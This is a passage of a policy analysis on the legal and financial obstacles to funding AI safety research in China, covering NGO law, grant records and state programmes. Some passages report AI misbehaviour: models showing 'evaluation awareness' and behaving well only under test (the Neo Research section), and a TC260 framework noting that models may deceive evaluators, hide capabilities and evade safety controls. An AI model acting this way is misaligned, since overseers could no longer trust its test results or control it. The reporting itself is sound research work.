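Nobody on the mainland may accept a foreign foundation's money for activities there unless the foundation has an office or a filed activity. The police can confiscate the money and, in serious cases, detain the people directly responsible for up to ten days. The same penalties apply to recipients who knew that the foundation hadn't registered or filed. Police who suspect a violation can search premises, copy documents and look at bank accounts.

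The ban covers work on the mainland, so it might allow a prize for a finished paper or a fellowship that a researcher spends in London. But *Overseas NGO Law FAQs* (2016), a guide from the month after the law passed, warned that the law could cover any collaboration with a Chinese institution or individual, or any funding of one. A careful recipient would ask the police or a lawyer before accepting even a small stipend.

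Foreign universities and research institutes in natural science and engineering come under other rules when they work with Chinese counterparts. A British university could run a joint alignment project with a Chinese one without registering under this law, but a grantmaker such as Coefficient Giving could not use the exemption for its own grants. Foreign individuals and companies also do not count as overseas NGOs under the law. A Chinese charity that accepts a gift from any of them must still go through approval and filing under the Charity Law.

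Adapting to the new law cost money. In October 2016, a few months before the law took effect, the Ford Foundation gave $350,000 to Give2Asia, an American charity that helps donors support groups in Asia. The grant, *General support and a recoverable grant for organizational business and regulatory transitions* (2016), was partly recoverable, meaning Ford could get some of the money back. It also included general support, so the amount is not a precise measure of compliance costs. Still, Ford thought the change serious enough to help an experienced intermediary adapt, and a small AI safety donor would have no comparable organisation to spread the cost over.

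The law seems to have changed where Chinese nonprofits got their money. ChinaTalk cites Shawn Shieh, a research associate at the British charity ODI, who found that many went from 80–90 percent foreign funding to 80–90 percent domestic in the years after the law passed. Growing Chinese philanthropy may account for part of the switch, but groups working on subjects that no Chinese donors funded would have lost their main source of money.

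### Why 539 billionaires have not produced a Coefficient Giving

ChinaTalk's explanation begins with the rapid growth of Chinese charity after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, which brought scandals, inconsistent regulation and official worry about grassroots groups. On this account, the government wanted private money for schools, hospitals and poverty relief, but didn't want charities to set their own political agenda. ChinaTalk quotes the scholars Angela Bies and Scott Kennedy, who call it a paradox that the state wants both a stronger charitable sector and limits on its advocacy. Such a system discourages donors like Coefficient Giving, which chooses its own causes, including some that few officials have thought about, and pays small organisations to work on them.

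A Chinese billionaire can lawfully set up a foundation for scientific research, because science has been a charitable purpose since 2016. Two million yuan was enough to start the Tigermed foundation, and everyone on Forbes's list has at least a billion dollars. A local office could refuse to register a foundation for alignment research, or could demand a supervisory unit, but the Charity Law doesn't require it to do either.

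Recipients face a harder legal problem than donors. In the United States, a foundation can support a nonprofit that three people started last year, but in Changshou those three people would first need a state body to sponsor them. A Chinese version of Coefficient Giving could pay for their registration and legal advice, but it couldn't make a state body sponsor them, so it might have plenty of money and very few independent groups to give it to.

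Other obstacles come from donors' guesses about how officials will use their discretion. A charity can lose its registration for funding activities that endanger national security or the public interest, and a donor might reasonably wonder whether research on slowing AI development would count. A donor with a large business to protect has much more at stake than the grant. There appears to be no public case of a billionaire trying and failing to register an AI safety foundation, which would be the best evidence that the law itself stops domestic donors.

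Private donors in China give to science on a large scale. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan in 2023, equivalent to 7,300 gifts of 2 million yuan. Health and education received even more, at 37 and 25 percent of donations according to ChinaTalk. These percentages depend on what counts as a donation. China Daily cites a Ministry of Civil Affairs total of more than 200 billion yuan ($28 billion), a third more than ChinaTalk's figure for 2023.

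The law makes gifts to established institutions especially easy. A company that gives to a university can put its name on the project and may get a tax deduction, without anyone having to register a new organisation. The published totals don't show how much of the research money goes this way. But most donations come from companies, and a named laboratory at a famous university does more for a company's reputation than a grant to an unknown three-person group.

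Chinese law therefore explains the lack of foreign money better than the lack of Chinese money. A domestic donor can already fund AI safety research legally, most easily by giving money to a university.

### Where 2 million yuan could go

Suppose an entrepreneur in Shanghai wants to give 2 million yuan, about $280,000, to three people who study why language models deceive their users. At the $30,000 a year that Lao Mein suggested for a competent graduate, the gift would cover their salaries for about three years, not counting computing and overheads.

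| Route | Permission | Donor's mainland tax relief | Delay | Loss of independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own registered nonprofit | Civil affairs department; in some districts also a supervisory unit | Only if the group is on the official list | Up to 30 days, or 90 with an extension, plus any review by a supervisory unit | Moderate: inspections, public reports, a Party role |
| Special fund in a Shanghai foundation | The foundation's council | Yes, if the foundation is on the list | No fixed limit; depends on the council | High: the foundation controls the money |
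| University host | The university | Yes, if the receiving foundation is on the list | No fixed limit; depends on the university | High: the university employs the researchers |
| Company | Ordinary business registration | None for a direct gift | Probably the shortest | Low until the money runs out |
| Nonprofit in Hong Kong or Singapore | Local registration, plus a police filing for work on the mainland | Probably none | At least 15 days' notice per activity; more than two years before it can open an office | Low abroad; on the mainland, depends on the partner |

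If the three researchers register their own nonprofit, they can choose its council and write its charter, which is the most freedom a charity can have. But once the donor has paid, the money belongs to the charity. If the group closes, whatever is left goes to a similar charity, not back to the donor or to the founders. The donor also can't name an "interested party" as beneficiary. This could be awkward if one of the researchers is the donor's relative or business partner, which is quite likely in such a small field.

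A special fund inside an existing foundation avoids the need to register. The Shanghai Civil Affairs Bureau's rules for these funds, *上海市基金会专项基金管理办法* (2026), took effect in May 2026 and leave them very little independence. A fund has no legal status, bank account or seal, and it must use the foundation's full name in public. A full-time employee of the foundation has to run the fund's management committee. The donor may sit on the committee but can't direct its decisions, and the foundation's Party organisation takes part in major ones. The researchers would have a lawful source of money, but they would need the foundation's agreement to change the direction of their work.

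A donor who wants more control can use a charitable trust, in which a charity or trust company manages the money for an agreed purpose. The trustee must file the documents within seven days, or the tax benefits are lost. The donor can appoint someone to supervise the trustee and can replace a trustee that breaks the terms. The researchers would still need a workplace and an employer.

**A university.** The donor signs an agreement with the university's foundation, and a professor hires the three researchers. They could get access to students and computers, and apply for state grants through the university. But the professor and the university decide who stays and what they work on. The donor has some protection, because a charity needs the donor's consent to change the purpose stated in the agreement. But if that purpose is just "trustworthy AI", the professor could spend all the money on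 research that has little to do with deception.

**A company** is probably the fastest route. The Charity Law allows organisations that aren't charities to do charitable work, and a company doesn't need a supervisory unit. The donor could give it money, invest in it, or buy research from it. The donor couldn't deduct a gift, because the company can't issue the receipt, and the company might owe income tax on it. An investment would give the donor shares and perhaps a vote. For about three years the researchers could study what they liked. After that they would need another backer or paying customers, who might want help with regulatory filings instead.

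The researchers could set up a nonprofit in Hong Kong or Singapore, but the donor would have to comply with China's foreign-exchange controls to send yuan there. If the donor invested in an overseas company instead, the State Council's new rules on outbound investment might also apply. They took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Han Kun Law Offices' *新法规目录* (2026), a monthly list of new regulations.

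The larger difficulty is getting the money back into the mainland. If the three researchers live in Beijing, their own Hong Kong nonprofit is an overseas NGO when it pays them for work there. It can't open a mainland office until it has been active for more than two years. Before then it needs a Chinese partner, such as a university or a registered nonprofit, to file the activity and hold the money. The researchers would again depend on the institutions they had hoped to avoid, and would also have to deal with the police. The route works much better if they move to Hong Kong or Singapore, but the mainland would then lose an independent group.

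The Charity Law also lets people give directly to beneficiaries, so the entrepreneur could transfer the money to the three researchers without going through an organisation. This requires no new registration, but the entrepreneur would get no tax deduction. The researchers would have no employer, no institutional name for their papers and no legal body that can sign a computing contract. If they have to deliver agreed work in return, the tax office may treat the gift as pay.

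A foreign foundation has fewer options. It can fund a university or a registered nonprofit through a filed temporary activity, but it can't fund a company. Each activity can last only a year, so a three-year project needs at least three filings, and the partner could lose interest or permission between filings.

US law also requires an American private foundation to establish that a foreign recipient is equivalent to a US public charity, or else to investigate it before the grant, sign a written agreement on how it will use the money and collect reports afterwards. The foundation must also check the recipient against US sanctions lists. Export rules apply if the project involves sending advanced chips or controlled technology, and are stricter for several Chinese universities on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. Most of this work costs nearly as much for a $280,000 grant as for one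 ten times larger, so a foundation has a reason to prefer bigger recipients or to pay an intermediary like Give2Asia to do the checking.

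## What foreign foundations' grant records show

Foreign foundations pay for some AI safety work related to China, but the identifiable grants in their published records went to organisations outside the mainland. Most of the money supports meetings between Chinese and Western scientists or research on Chinese AI policy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major Western funder of AI safety, publishes a list of the grants it has recommended since 2019, and none of the recipients is recognisably in mainland China.

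The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which calls itself a "virtual fund", collects applications, asks a changing group of independent assessors to judge them, and recommends which ones rich donors should fund. The main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money also backs Coefficient Giving, joined him in the 2026 round. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, contributed to some earlier rounds.

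### Who received the money

The Safe AI Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, small meetings at which senior Chinese and Western scientists try to agree on the dangers of advanced AI and what to do about them. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to the forum, totalling $1,167,513, for its work on AI policy. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $580,000 for the forum and $500,000 for the dialogues, bringing the total to about $2.25 million.

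Meetings can influence Chinese policy even if nobody in China receives a grant. The Carnegie Endowment traces CnAISDA to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned about AI in the late 2010s. It argues that international activity helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though still one that ranked below economic growth. It gives two examples, both of which included prominent Chinese figures: the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and a statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. This suggests that the dialogues could have a similar influence but doesn't measure whether they did. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $931,000 in general support for the Center for AI Safety in 2023, so the fund's donors may have influenced Chinese policy through a grant with no visible connection to China.

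The Oxford China Policy Lab has received more from the fund than the Safe AI Forum has. Blomquist, writing on behalf of the lab, described plans for a research agenda on how rivalry between the United States and China affects AI development and governance. The fund's list confirms that it awarded the lab $480,000 in 2025 and pledged up to $239,000 more in matching funds. The donor pays a matching pledge only if the recipient raises money elsewhere, so the lab could have received at most $719,000 from that round. In 2026 the award rose to $1,395,000, with a matching pledge of $206,000. Moskovitz supplied almost 90% of the $1,395,000.

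Open Philanthropy also paid for a Carnegie Endowment project on international AI governance, led by Matt Sheehan. Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, from an online database that copies funders' descriptions, lists a two-year grant of $597,717 from March 2022. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2025), from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists a second two-year grant of $443,732 from April 2025. The 2025 grant also covers research on frontier AI companies, so probably only part of the money went to work on China. Shao interviewed Sheehan about Chinese regulation and what AI safety means in China in *Matt Sheehan on China's AI policies*. Carnegie publishes some of the most detailed English-language work on AI safety in China, so outsiders' knowledge of the field partly depends on the same Western donors that fund the field.

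Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, does the most technical work of the four recipients. According to the South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026), Neo reported in June 2026 that Chinese models were showing early signs of "evaluation awareness", the ability to recognise when someone is testing them. A model with this ability could behave well only during safety tests. A laboratory in Beijing could do the same research, but Neo can take Tallinn's money without a filing with the Chinese police.

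| Recipient | Funder | Year | Amount | Matching pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI Forum | Open Philanthropy | Not given | $1,167,513 | – |
| Safe AI Forum | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024 | $1,080,000 | – |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2022 | $10,000 | – |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2023 | $253,000, of which $252,000 from the Future of Life Institute | – |
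| Oxford China Policy Lab | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024 | $219,000 | – |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $480,000 | $239,000 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2026 | $1,395,000 | $206,000 |
| Carnegie Endowment | Open Philanthropy | 2022 | $597,717 | – |
| Carnegie Endowment | Open Philanthropy | 2025 | $443,732 | – |
| Neo Research | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2026 | $553,000 | $114,000 |

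These grants come to about $6.2 million, plus $559,000 in pledges. The true total is probably higher, since Coefficient Giving has made more than 2,600 grants on all subjects, by Longterm Wiki's count, and the Future of Life Institute also makes grants outside the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Even several times as much would be little for the field. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, an average of more than $11 million a day.

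Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. ChinaTalk's estimate that Western philanthropists together give $250 million to $600 million a year therefore looks too low for 2026, although some of Coefficient Giving's commitments cover two or three years of spending. China's share is also small at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where the Oxford China Policy Lab and Neo Research account for about 3 percent of the $63.64 million that the fund expects its donors to distribute from the 2026 main round.

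Grants for translation and training for Chinese speakers are harder to find. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025), a page about another grant, links to an award of $653,072 to Tlön, an organisation that translates and distributes material on AI safety, global catastrophic risks and effective altruism. The summary doesn't name any languages, so we can't count the award as support for Chinese translation. The Singapore AI Safety Hub received $774,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 and 2026, plus pledges. The hub may well reach some Chinese speakers, but the stated purpose of the funding is only general support.

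### Why a Chinese group might be missing

The simplest explanation is that few Chinese groups applied. Foundations seldom publish their applications, so an outsider can't tell whether a country sent none or many weak ones. Funders do invite applications from abroad. For example, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which had a January 2026 deadline, welcomed individuals and organisations worldwide. But a founder in Chengdu would need to hear about the call, write a proposal in English and know of a lawful way to receive the money.

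Refusal is also common. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from effective altruists and makes many small grants, accepted 37.4 percent of all applications from January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). Suppose another fund accepted applications at the same rate, and each Chinese group that applied had the same independent chance. The fund would refuse all of them about 10 percent of the time if five applied, and about 1 percent of the time if ten did. Ordinary refusals could therefore explain a complete absence of Chinese groups from a fund's records if a handful applied, but not if dozens did, unless the fund judged them more harshly than other applicants.

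A funder might pass over a Chinese group for legal reasons. If it knows it can't lawfully pay an unregistered group in Beijing, it has no reason to assess the group's research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants can't show how often this happened, because the fund started in 2019, two years after China's overseas NGO law took effect, so it has no earlier grants to compare. Its support for organisations in Singapore suggests that the subject of China doesn't deter its donors and that location matters more.

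Money can also reach China through an intermediary. Tallinn gave the Long-Term Future Fund about $2.8 million in 2021 and 2023 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose grant list doesn't show who eventually received the money. Good Ventures lists an older grant, outside AI, of $613,380 over three years for the Carnegie Endowment to study Chinese and Indian views of biosecurity. Carnegie planned to work with its own centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so some of the grant may have paid for work in mainland China, but a search by recipient would find only an American think tank.

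Bergal and colleagues state that 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million between them, asked the Long-Term Future Fund to leave them out of its public reports. They accounted for about a sixth of the 327 grants that the fund paid out. Their grants averaged about $27,000, roughly a year's pay for a graduate researcher in China by Lao Mein's estimate. There is no evidence that any of the 52 was in China. A researcher on the mainland would have good reason to ask for privacy, since the police can punish people who accept unfiled foreign money, but many people elsewhere also have reasons to keep a grant private.

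The published grants are therefore good evidence that foreign funders have no large, open programme of support for independent groups in China. They are of little use for judging how often individuals receive small grants, the kind a researcher working alone would most likely get.

### What limits the funders, and what Project Tailwind may change

Foundations' grants for work in China are limited partly by what the foundations know about the country. Before Open Philanthropy had its own website, its founders gave $100,000 to the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, for work in India and China. Their explanation, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Brookings Institution*, was that they had concentrated on American policy because they understood it better than policy elsewhere and thought philanthropy could achieve a lot there. The Brookings grant was an exception. In the later grants to Carnegie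 and the Oxford China Policy Lab, the funder similarly pays Western specialists who understand China and doesn't have to judge Chinese organisations itself.

Coefficient Giving stresses in its 2026 update that a shortage of staff to assess proposals limits its grantmaking, and it expects to keep refusing many good ones. One of its staff argues in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but depend on a tiny number of advisers who can find and check opportunities.

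A shortage of grantmakers especially hurts small Chinese groups, because the legal checks take nearly as long for a small grant as for a large one. Coefficient Giving has been moving towards larger grants, and recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. It has also become faster. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. A foreign-funded activity in mainland China requires 15 days' notice, which is longer than that approval took.

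Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations, doesn't mention China. Coefficient Giving is recruiting talent scouts, offering a bounty to people who refer successful founders, and planning pitch days and workshops with other organisations. It wants founders who care more about solving large problems than about profit, and it regards talented people as the scarcest resource.

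Tailwind could still help a Chinese founder who is willing to work in Singapore or London, and a scout with good contacts in Beijing might find people whom English-language calls have missed. But the scheme does not address the shortage of lawful recipients on the mainland. It could make independent work there scarcer, because a researcher who wins a large grant abroad has a strong reason to leave. ChinaTalk expects new philanthropic money to allow much more ambitious work in the West and asks how it will affect the gap with China. The gap will probably grow unless there is a change in how the money can enter the country.

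Coefficient Giving could make Tailwind more useful to mainland groups by paying an intermediary like Give2Asia to handle many small grants. But Beijing would have to tolerate the intermediary, and someone in Washington would probably object.

### Objections in Washington and Beijing

American policy has become less friendly to cooperation with China. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told federal agencies to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, has since blamed American opposition to AI on Chinese and Russian state media, a network of American nonprofits and foreign billionaires in *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), written by its head of research, Sam Lyman.

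Lyman is mainly concerned with campaigns against data centres and export controls, and has little to say about safety research. He cites public material for many of his individual claims:

- China's state broadcaster CGTN blamed data centres for higher American energy prices in an October 2025 video, and *China Daily* ran a similar article in March 2026.
- Neville Roy Singham, an American who lives in Shanghai, gave about $278 million to six US nonprofits between 2017 and 2023, according to a Fox News Digital review.
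- The Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss's foundation gave $1,255,000 in 2024 to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform, which later signed a letter calling for a national moratorium on new data centres.

Lyman infers that there is a single influence campaign. He points out that two outlets in Singham's network published related articles on the same day, and that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a moratorium bill 107 days after the letter. But more than 230 organisations signed the letter, and a senator who agreed with them could have drafted a bill in that time without foreign help. The Bitcoin Policy Institute concedes that it doesn't know whether the different groups formally coordinate, and that the authorities have not charged any organisation in Singham's network under the US foreign agents law.

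Some of the evidence is weaker than Lyman's conclusion suggests. He writes that payments from Singham in India "were judicially identified as flowing from the Chinese government", but his evidence is a Delhi Police chargesheet, which is an accusation and not a court's finding. The evidence linking the billionaires to China is weaker still. Lyman cites a study that traced more than $39 million in foreign donations to 12 groups opposed to data centres, but the donors were mainly Swiss, British and Danish.

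The institute also has an interest in the outcome. It has spent two years arguing that American leadership in computing infrastructure is essential to national security, and a moratorium on data centres would work against that goal. Lyman was public policy director at Riot Platforms, a digital asset and AI infrastructure company, and later advised the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. None of this makes his documents false, but it gives readers reason to check how he connects them.

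The accusations closest to AI safety concern two Chinese academics. On 29 April 2026, Sanders held a panel at the US Capitol on the existential threat of AI. Two of the four speakers were Xue Lan, who teaches at Tsinghua University and advises China's State Council, and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The Bitcoin Policy Institute shows that both men had appeared repeatedly in Chinese state media and that Xue has an official post. It infers that they came to Washington to advance Beijing's effort to slow American AI. Zeng's earlier work suggests another motive. In 2023 his centre was already asking people in China whether they would support a pause in AI development, which would be odd if he wanted only the United States to slow down.

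Lyman includes no response from the people and groups he accuses, but he quotes some earlier defences. In 2021 the People's Forum, one of the nonprofits Singham funds, said he was a Marxist who had sold his company and given most of his wealth to nonprofits for political education and culture. CodePink, an anti-war group in the same network, signed a letter defending the network in 2023. At the panel, Xue called the idea of an AI race between the two countries inaccurate and argued for "safe zones" of cooperation.

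The Bitcoin Policy Institute doesn't mention Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Safe AI Forum or Concordia AI. It objects to foreign money in the United States, while the grants to the forum and the Oxford lab are Western money for work on China. But its argument could still hurt them, because if inviting Zeng and Xue counts as foreign influence, so might a dialogue meant to bring such scientists together with Western ones. The institute also wants Congress to make American nonprofits disclose foreign money for policy advocacy. Depending on its wording, such a law could apply to money from Tallinn, an Estonian who has funded several American groups that work on AI policy.

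Chinese officials have similar worries about foreign money. According to ChinaTalk, the overseas NGO law was partly meant to limit the influence in China of foreign organisations such as human rights groups. It adds that the Party is commonly thought to regard warnings about AI as Western paranoia or a strategy to hold China back. In ChinaTalk's view, Beijing would probably not allow large-scale foreign funding even if it fully accepted the case for addressing AI risks.

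Besides the police filing, a Chinese group that took American money would have to worry that officials could easily suspect the funder's motives, especially if the group studied whether China should slow down AI development. Domestic donors and universities might then stay away too. A professor who attends the dialogues takes less of a risk, because he or she keeps a Chinese employer and salary. This may be one reason foreign donors have found it easier to fund meetings with Chinese scientists than independent groups in China.

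## State money, state-linked institutes and counts of published papers

Professors in China can apply for state research grants that most independent groups cannot get. Since 2024 some of these grants have covered alignment, though the amounts offered look small. State-linked institutes test models and write standards, and most of the groups that regularly publish safety papers are at universities.

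### From no major investment to a few small grants

In January 2024, Concordia AI judged that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024). Concordia AI had looked for grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which funds basic research, and for government plans and pilot schemes.

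Fu Jie, a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology who worked on interpretability, told Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30 percent of his time on safety, partly because he couldn't get enough funding, especially from industry. He said many researchers did safety work in their own time, and that this work didn't necessarily help his career.

Some prominent people in Chinese AI had already asked for far more. In November 2023 Lee Kai-Fu, a former head of Google China who had just founded an AI company, proposed that at least a fifth of AI researchers should work on safety. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University suggested devoting 10 percent of capital to it. Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner in China, and Xue Lan signed an international call for a third of AI research and development funding to go to safety. There appears to be no published figure for the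 share of Chinese state AI spending that goes to safety, so outsiders can't compare it with these targets.

Sixth Tone also mentioned a new grant programme for the safety and evaluation of generative AI, announced in December 2023. This was probably the NSFC's special programme on basic research in generative AI, which Hong Kong Baptist University (HKBU) advertised to its staff that winter. One of its six topics was how to align large models with human values and make them safe, and another was how to evaluate them automatically. Each project would receive 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for one year from March 2024. At the pay Lao Mein suggested, that would cover two graduates' salaries for the year and leave about $10,000 for computing.

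It is unclear how much of this was frontier safety. The NSFC wrote in its guide to the programme that it wanted to solve safety and trust problems in model outputs through better training data, alignment and added knowledge. A project on chatbots that deceive users would fit this aim, but so would one on false medical advice or forbidden political content.

The NSFC went somewhat further in late 2024, in a programme on data science and AI. The programme guide lists incomplete rules on governance and safety among the weaknesses of Chinese AI, alongside poor data and high computing costs. One of the programme's three research areas is "reliable and controllable" AI governance and safety. The other two are the mathematics of data and new techniques for generative AI, so safety again shared a budget with work on making models more capable.

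A longer-running NSFC programme funds "explainable and generalisable" AI. The NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program*, which Georgetown University has published in English, covers large generative models as well as brain-inspired ones. The 2026 guide starts from the poor robustness and explainability of deep learning, which also concern safety researchers, but its three main questions are about the mathematical principles of deep learning, methods that combine learning with explicit rules, and applications in science. Mathematical work on why neural networks perform well on new data may eventually help safety researchers, but it is much less directly relevant than examining a chatbot's internal workings to find out whether it is lying.

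On 30 September 2026 the NSFC published eight more calls, on subjects from gene regulation to neutrinos. 科学网's *自然科学基金委发布8个项目申请指南* (2026) lists their titles, none of which mentions AI safety. Titles are a poor guide, though, since the 2024 alignment topic was inside a programme whose title mentioned only generative AI. The call most likely to include AI safety is for a joint AI fund with the city of Shenzhen.

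The government also has a national major project on new-generation AI, which supports much larger teams. It opened a call in June 2026 and another in November, for 2027. The public notice for the June call states who may apply, but the topics are in an annex. In *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026), NYU Shanghai told its researchers to log in or email its grants office for the full guide. The public notice therefore helps establish who is eligible, but not how much the state spends on safety.

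Concordia's judgement of January 2024 is now partly out of date. The state has offered grants explicitly for alignment and has made safety a research area in a national programme. But these calls do not amount to a large programme for frontier safety, and the only known sum for alignment is 500,000 yuan per project. Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, still included funding among its topics in October 2026, in Brief #30.

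### Who may apply

The NSFC's rules are the strictest. Applicants to its generative AI programme needed a senior professional title and an employer that the NSFC had registered as a host institution. Postdoctoral researchers and graduate students couldn't apply. The host rule affects established universities too. HKBU, in Hong Kong, told its staff to apply through its research institute in Shenzhen.

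If the three Shanghai researchers who study deception in language models applied for one of these grants, the NSFC would reject their proposal without reading it because they have no host institution. They would have to join a professor's project. They may not find out that a suitable topic exists, because the NSFC publishes many of its guides on an online grants system that asks host institutions and applicants to log in.

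Universities, research institutes, companies and other bodies can apply to the national major project without a host of this kind if they are registered on the mainland and have independent legal status. Some institutions in Hong Kong and Macau are also eligible. A social enterprise registered as a company could therefore apply in its own name, so the host rule doesn't exclude independent groups from all state funding.

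A small group would still struggle to meet the conditions. The June call required applicants to have registered before 30 May 2025, more than a year before the application deadline of 17 July 2026. The November call moved the registration cutoff to 30 January 2026. Under both calls, the leader of a project or of any of its parts must have a doctorate or a senior title and spend at least six months a year on it. Lao Mein, who had one semester of graduate study, would not have qualified as a leader.

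Each application also needs a recommendation from an approved body, such as a provincial science department or a ministry's science office. The recommender must vouch that the application is truthful. This is much like finding a supervisory unit to register a nonprofit, since in both cases an official must take responsibility for a group they may not know.

Size is probably the biggest obstacle. A project must meet all the targets that the guide sets for its topic, so applicants can't choose only the part that interests them. The rules allow up to five parts and about ten participating organisations, which suggests that officials expect large teams. A group of three could hardly lead such a project, but it could join one. The participants sign an agreement beforehand on tasks, money and intellectual property, so a small company could receive a share of the money and keep its own staff and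 management. It would still need a larger institution to invite it.

The rules also bar anyone who already leads a national major project, or a project under the national key research programme, from leading another one here. A professor who could work on either safety or another subject would have to give up a large grant in the other field to lead a safety project. In Fu's experience, safety work didn't reliably help a career, so many would probably choose the other field.

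Local grants can be easier to get. In April 2025 Shanghai's science commission and Shanghai AI Laboratory announced grants for basic research on large models (上海市科学技术委员会, *关于发布2025年上海市"通用人工智能大模型"基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知*, 2025). The first topics were open to any organisation in the city, including those without the legal status of a company or nonprofit.

| Programme | University group | Small company | Partnership or other unincorporated body |
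|---|---|---|---|
| NSFC generative AI grants, 2024 | Yes, if the university is a registered host | Only if the NSFC has registered it as a host | Only if the NSFC has registered it as a host |
| National major project on AI, 2026 | Yes, with a recommendation | Yes, with a recommendation, if it registered early enough | No |
| Shanghai grants for large models, 2025 | Yes, if in Shanghai | Yes, if in Shanghai | Yes, if in Shanghai |

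The Shanghai grants were worth 500,000 yuan each for a year, the same as the NSFC's, but the first topics were not about safety. They included robots that learn new skills by themselves and models that keep evolving on their own and improve by working with other models. Scientists at the Beijing dialogue in March 2024 had wanted no AI system to improve itself without human approval, so Shanghai was paying for research close to something they hoped to restrict. If the city offered the same grants for alignment, an independent group could apply directly.

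### What the state-linked bodies can fund or test

CnAISDA has no grants to give and no laboratory for testing models. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represented China in international discussions of AI and also advised the government. The British and American institutes, by contrast, test models and do research. ChinaTalk describes CnAISDA as a network of people who already work elsewhere, with no budget or staff of its own. Its Chinese name includes the term for "research network", and its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University.

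The coalition's members are universities, government-backed research centres such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. According to Singer and colleagues, the coalition saves the government from having to choose a winner among them. They were surprised that it included the China Center for Information Industry Development, which had done little on AI. They suggest that the center may be there to provide administrative support or to speak for industrial development.

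CnAISDA gives a platform to influential people, including Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Singer and colleagues think a speech by President Xi Jinping may show the group's influence on China's leaders, but they attribute the government's support mostly to a wish to take part in international discussions. They chose the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 as an early test of whether CnAISDA mattered within China.

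CnAISDA held a plenary session on safety at the conference, which Premier Li Qiang opened, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Xi attended for the first time in July 2026. Their visits gave the conference political weight but did not give CnAISDA the power to inspect models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing from June 2026, argues that neither China nor the United States has institutions that combine the technical capacity to evaluate models with authority over national security.

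CnAISDA's members do the testing. According to ChinAI, the government think tank CAICT invited companies to register their models for its 2026 assessments, planned the tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publicise the results. Companies that expect to do badly can presumably stay away, so the published results may make the industry look better than it is. Singer and colleagues also warn that the nature and quality of the members' evaluations are sometimes unclear.

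Shanghai AI Laboratory has the widest role. It builds models, studies their safety, publishes tests and helped issue the Shanghai grants. SALAD-Bench, one of its sets of test questions, covers biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. Another, FLAMES, combines ordinary tests of harmlessness with tests of Chinese values such as harmony. In 2026 the laboratory also released a safety platform called Shu'an.

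Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the AI safety working group of TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. ChinaTalk calls this group arguably the most consequential AI safety body in China. Standards bodies decide what other organisations test for, though they don't normally fund research. If the group wrote a standard for testing whether models hide their abilities, companies would have a reason to buy such tests and universities would have a reason to develop them.

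At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's evaluations, according to *AI Safety in China*. The priorities TC260 published a few days later were mostly about existing products. They included grading the security of AI applications, protecting personal data and regulating chatbots that imitate people. The item closest to frontier safety was the safety of agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Concordia's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page TC260 report that sets out 11 threats from agents and proposes eight standards.

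In September 2026 TC260 issued the third version of its AI safety governance framework, which recognises that models may deceive evaluators, conceal capabilities and get around safety controls. However, according to a SemiAnalysis review reported by The Indian Express, the framework creates no mandatory duties that depend on how capable a model is. A developer can therefore release a much more capable model without having to publish more about its dangers. The review also found that developers had published safety results at or before launch for only nine of the 857 Chinese models.

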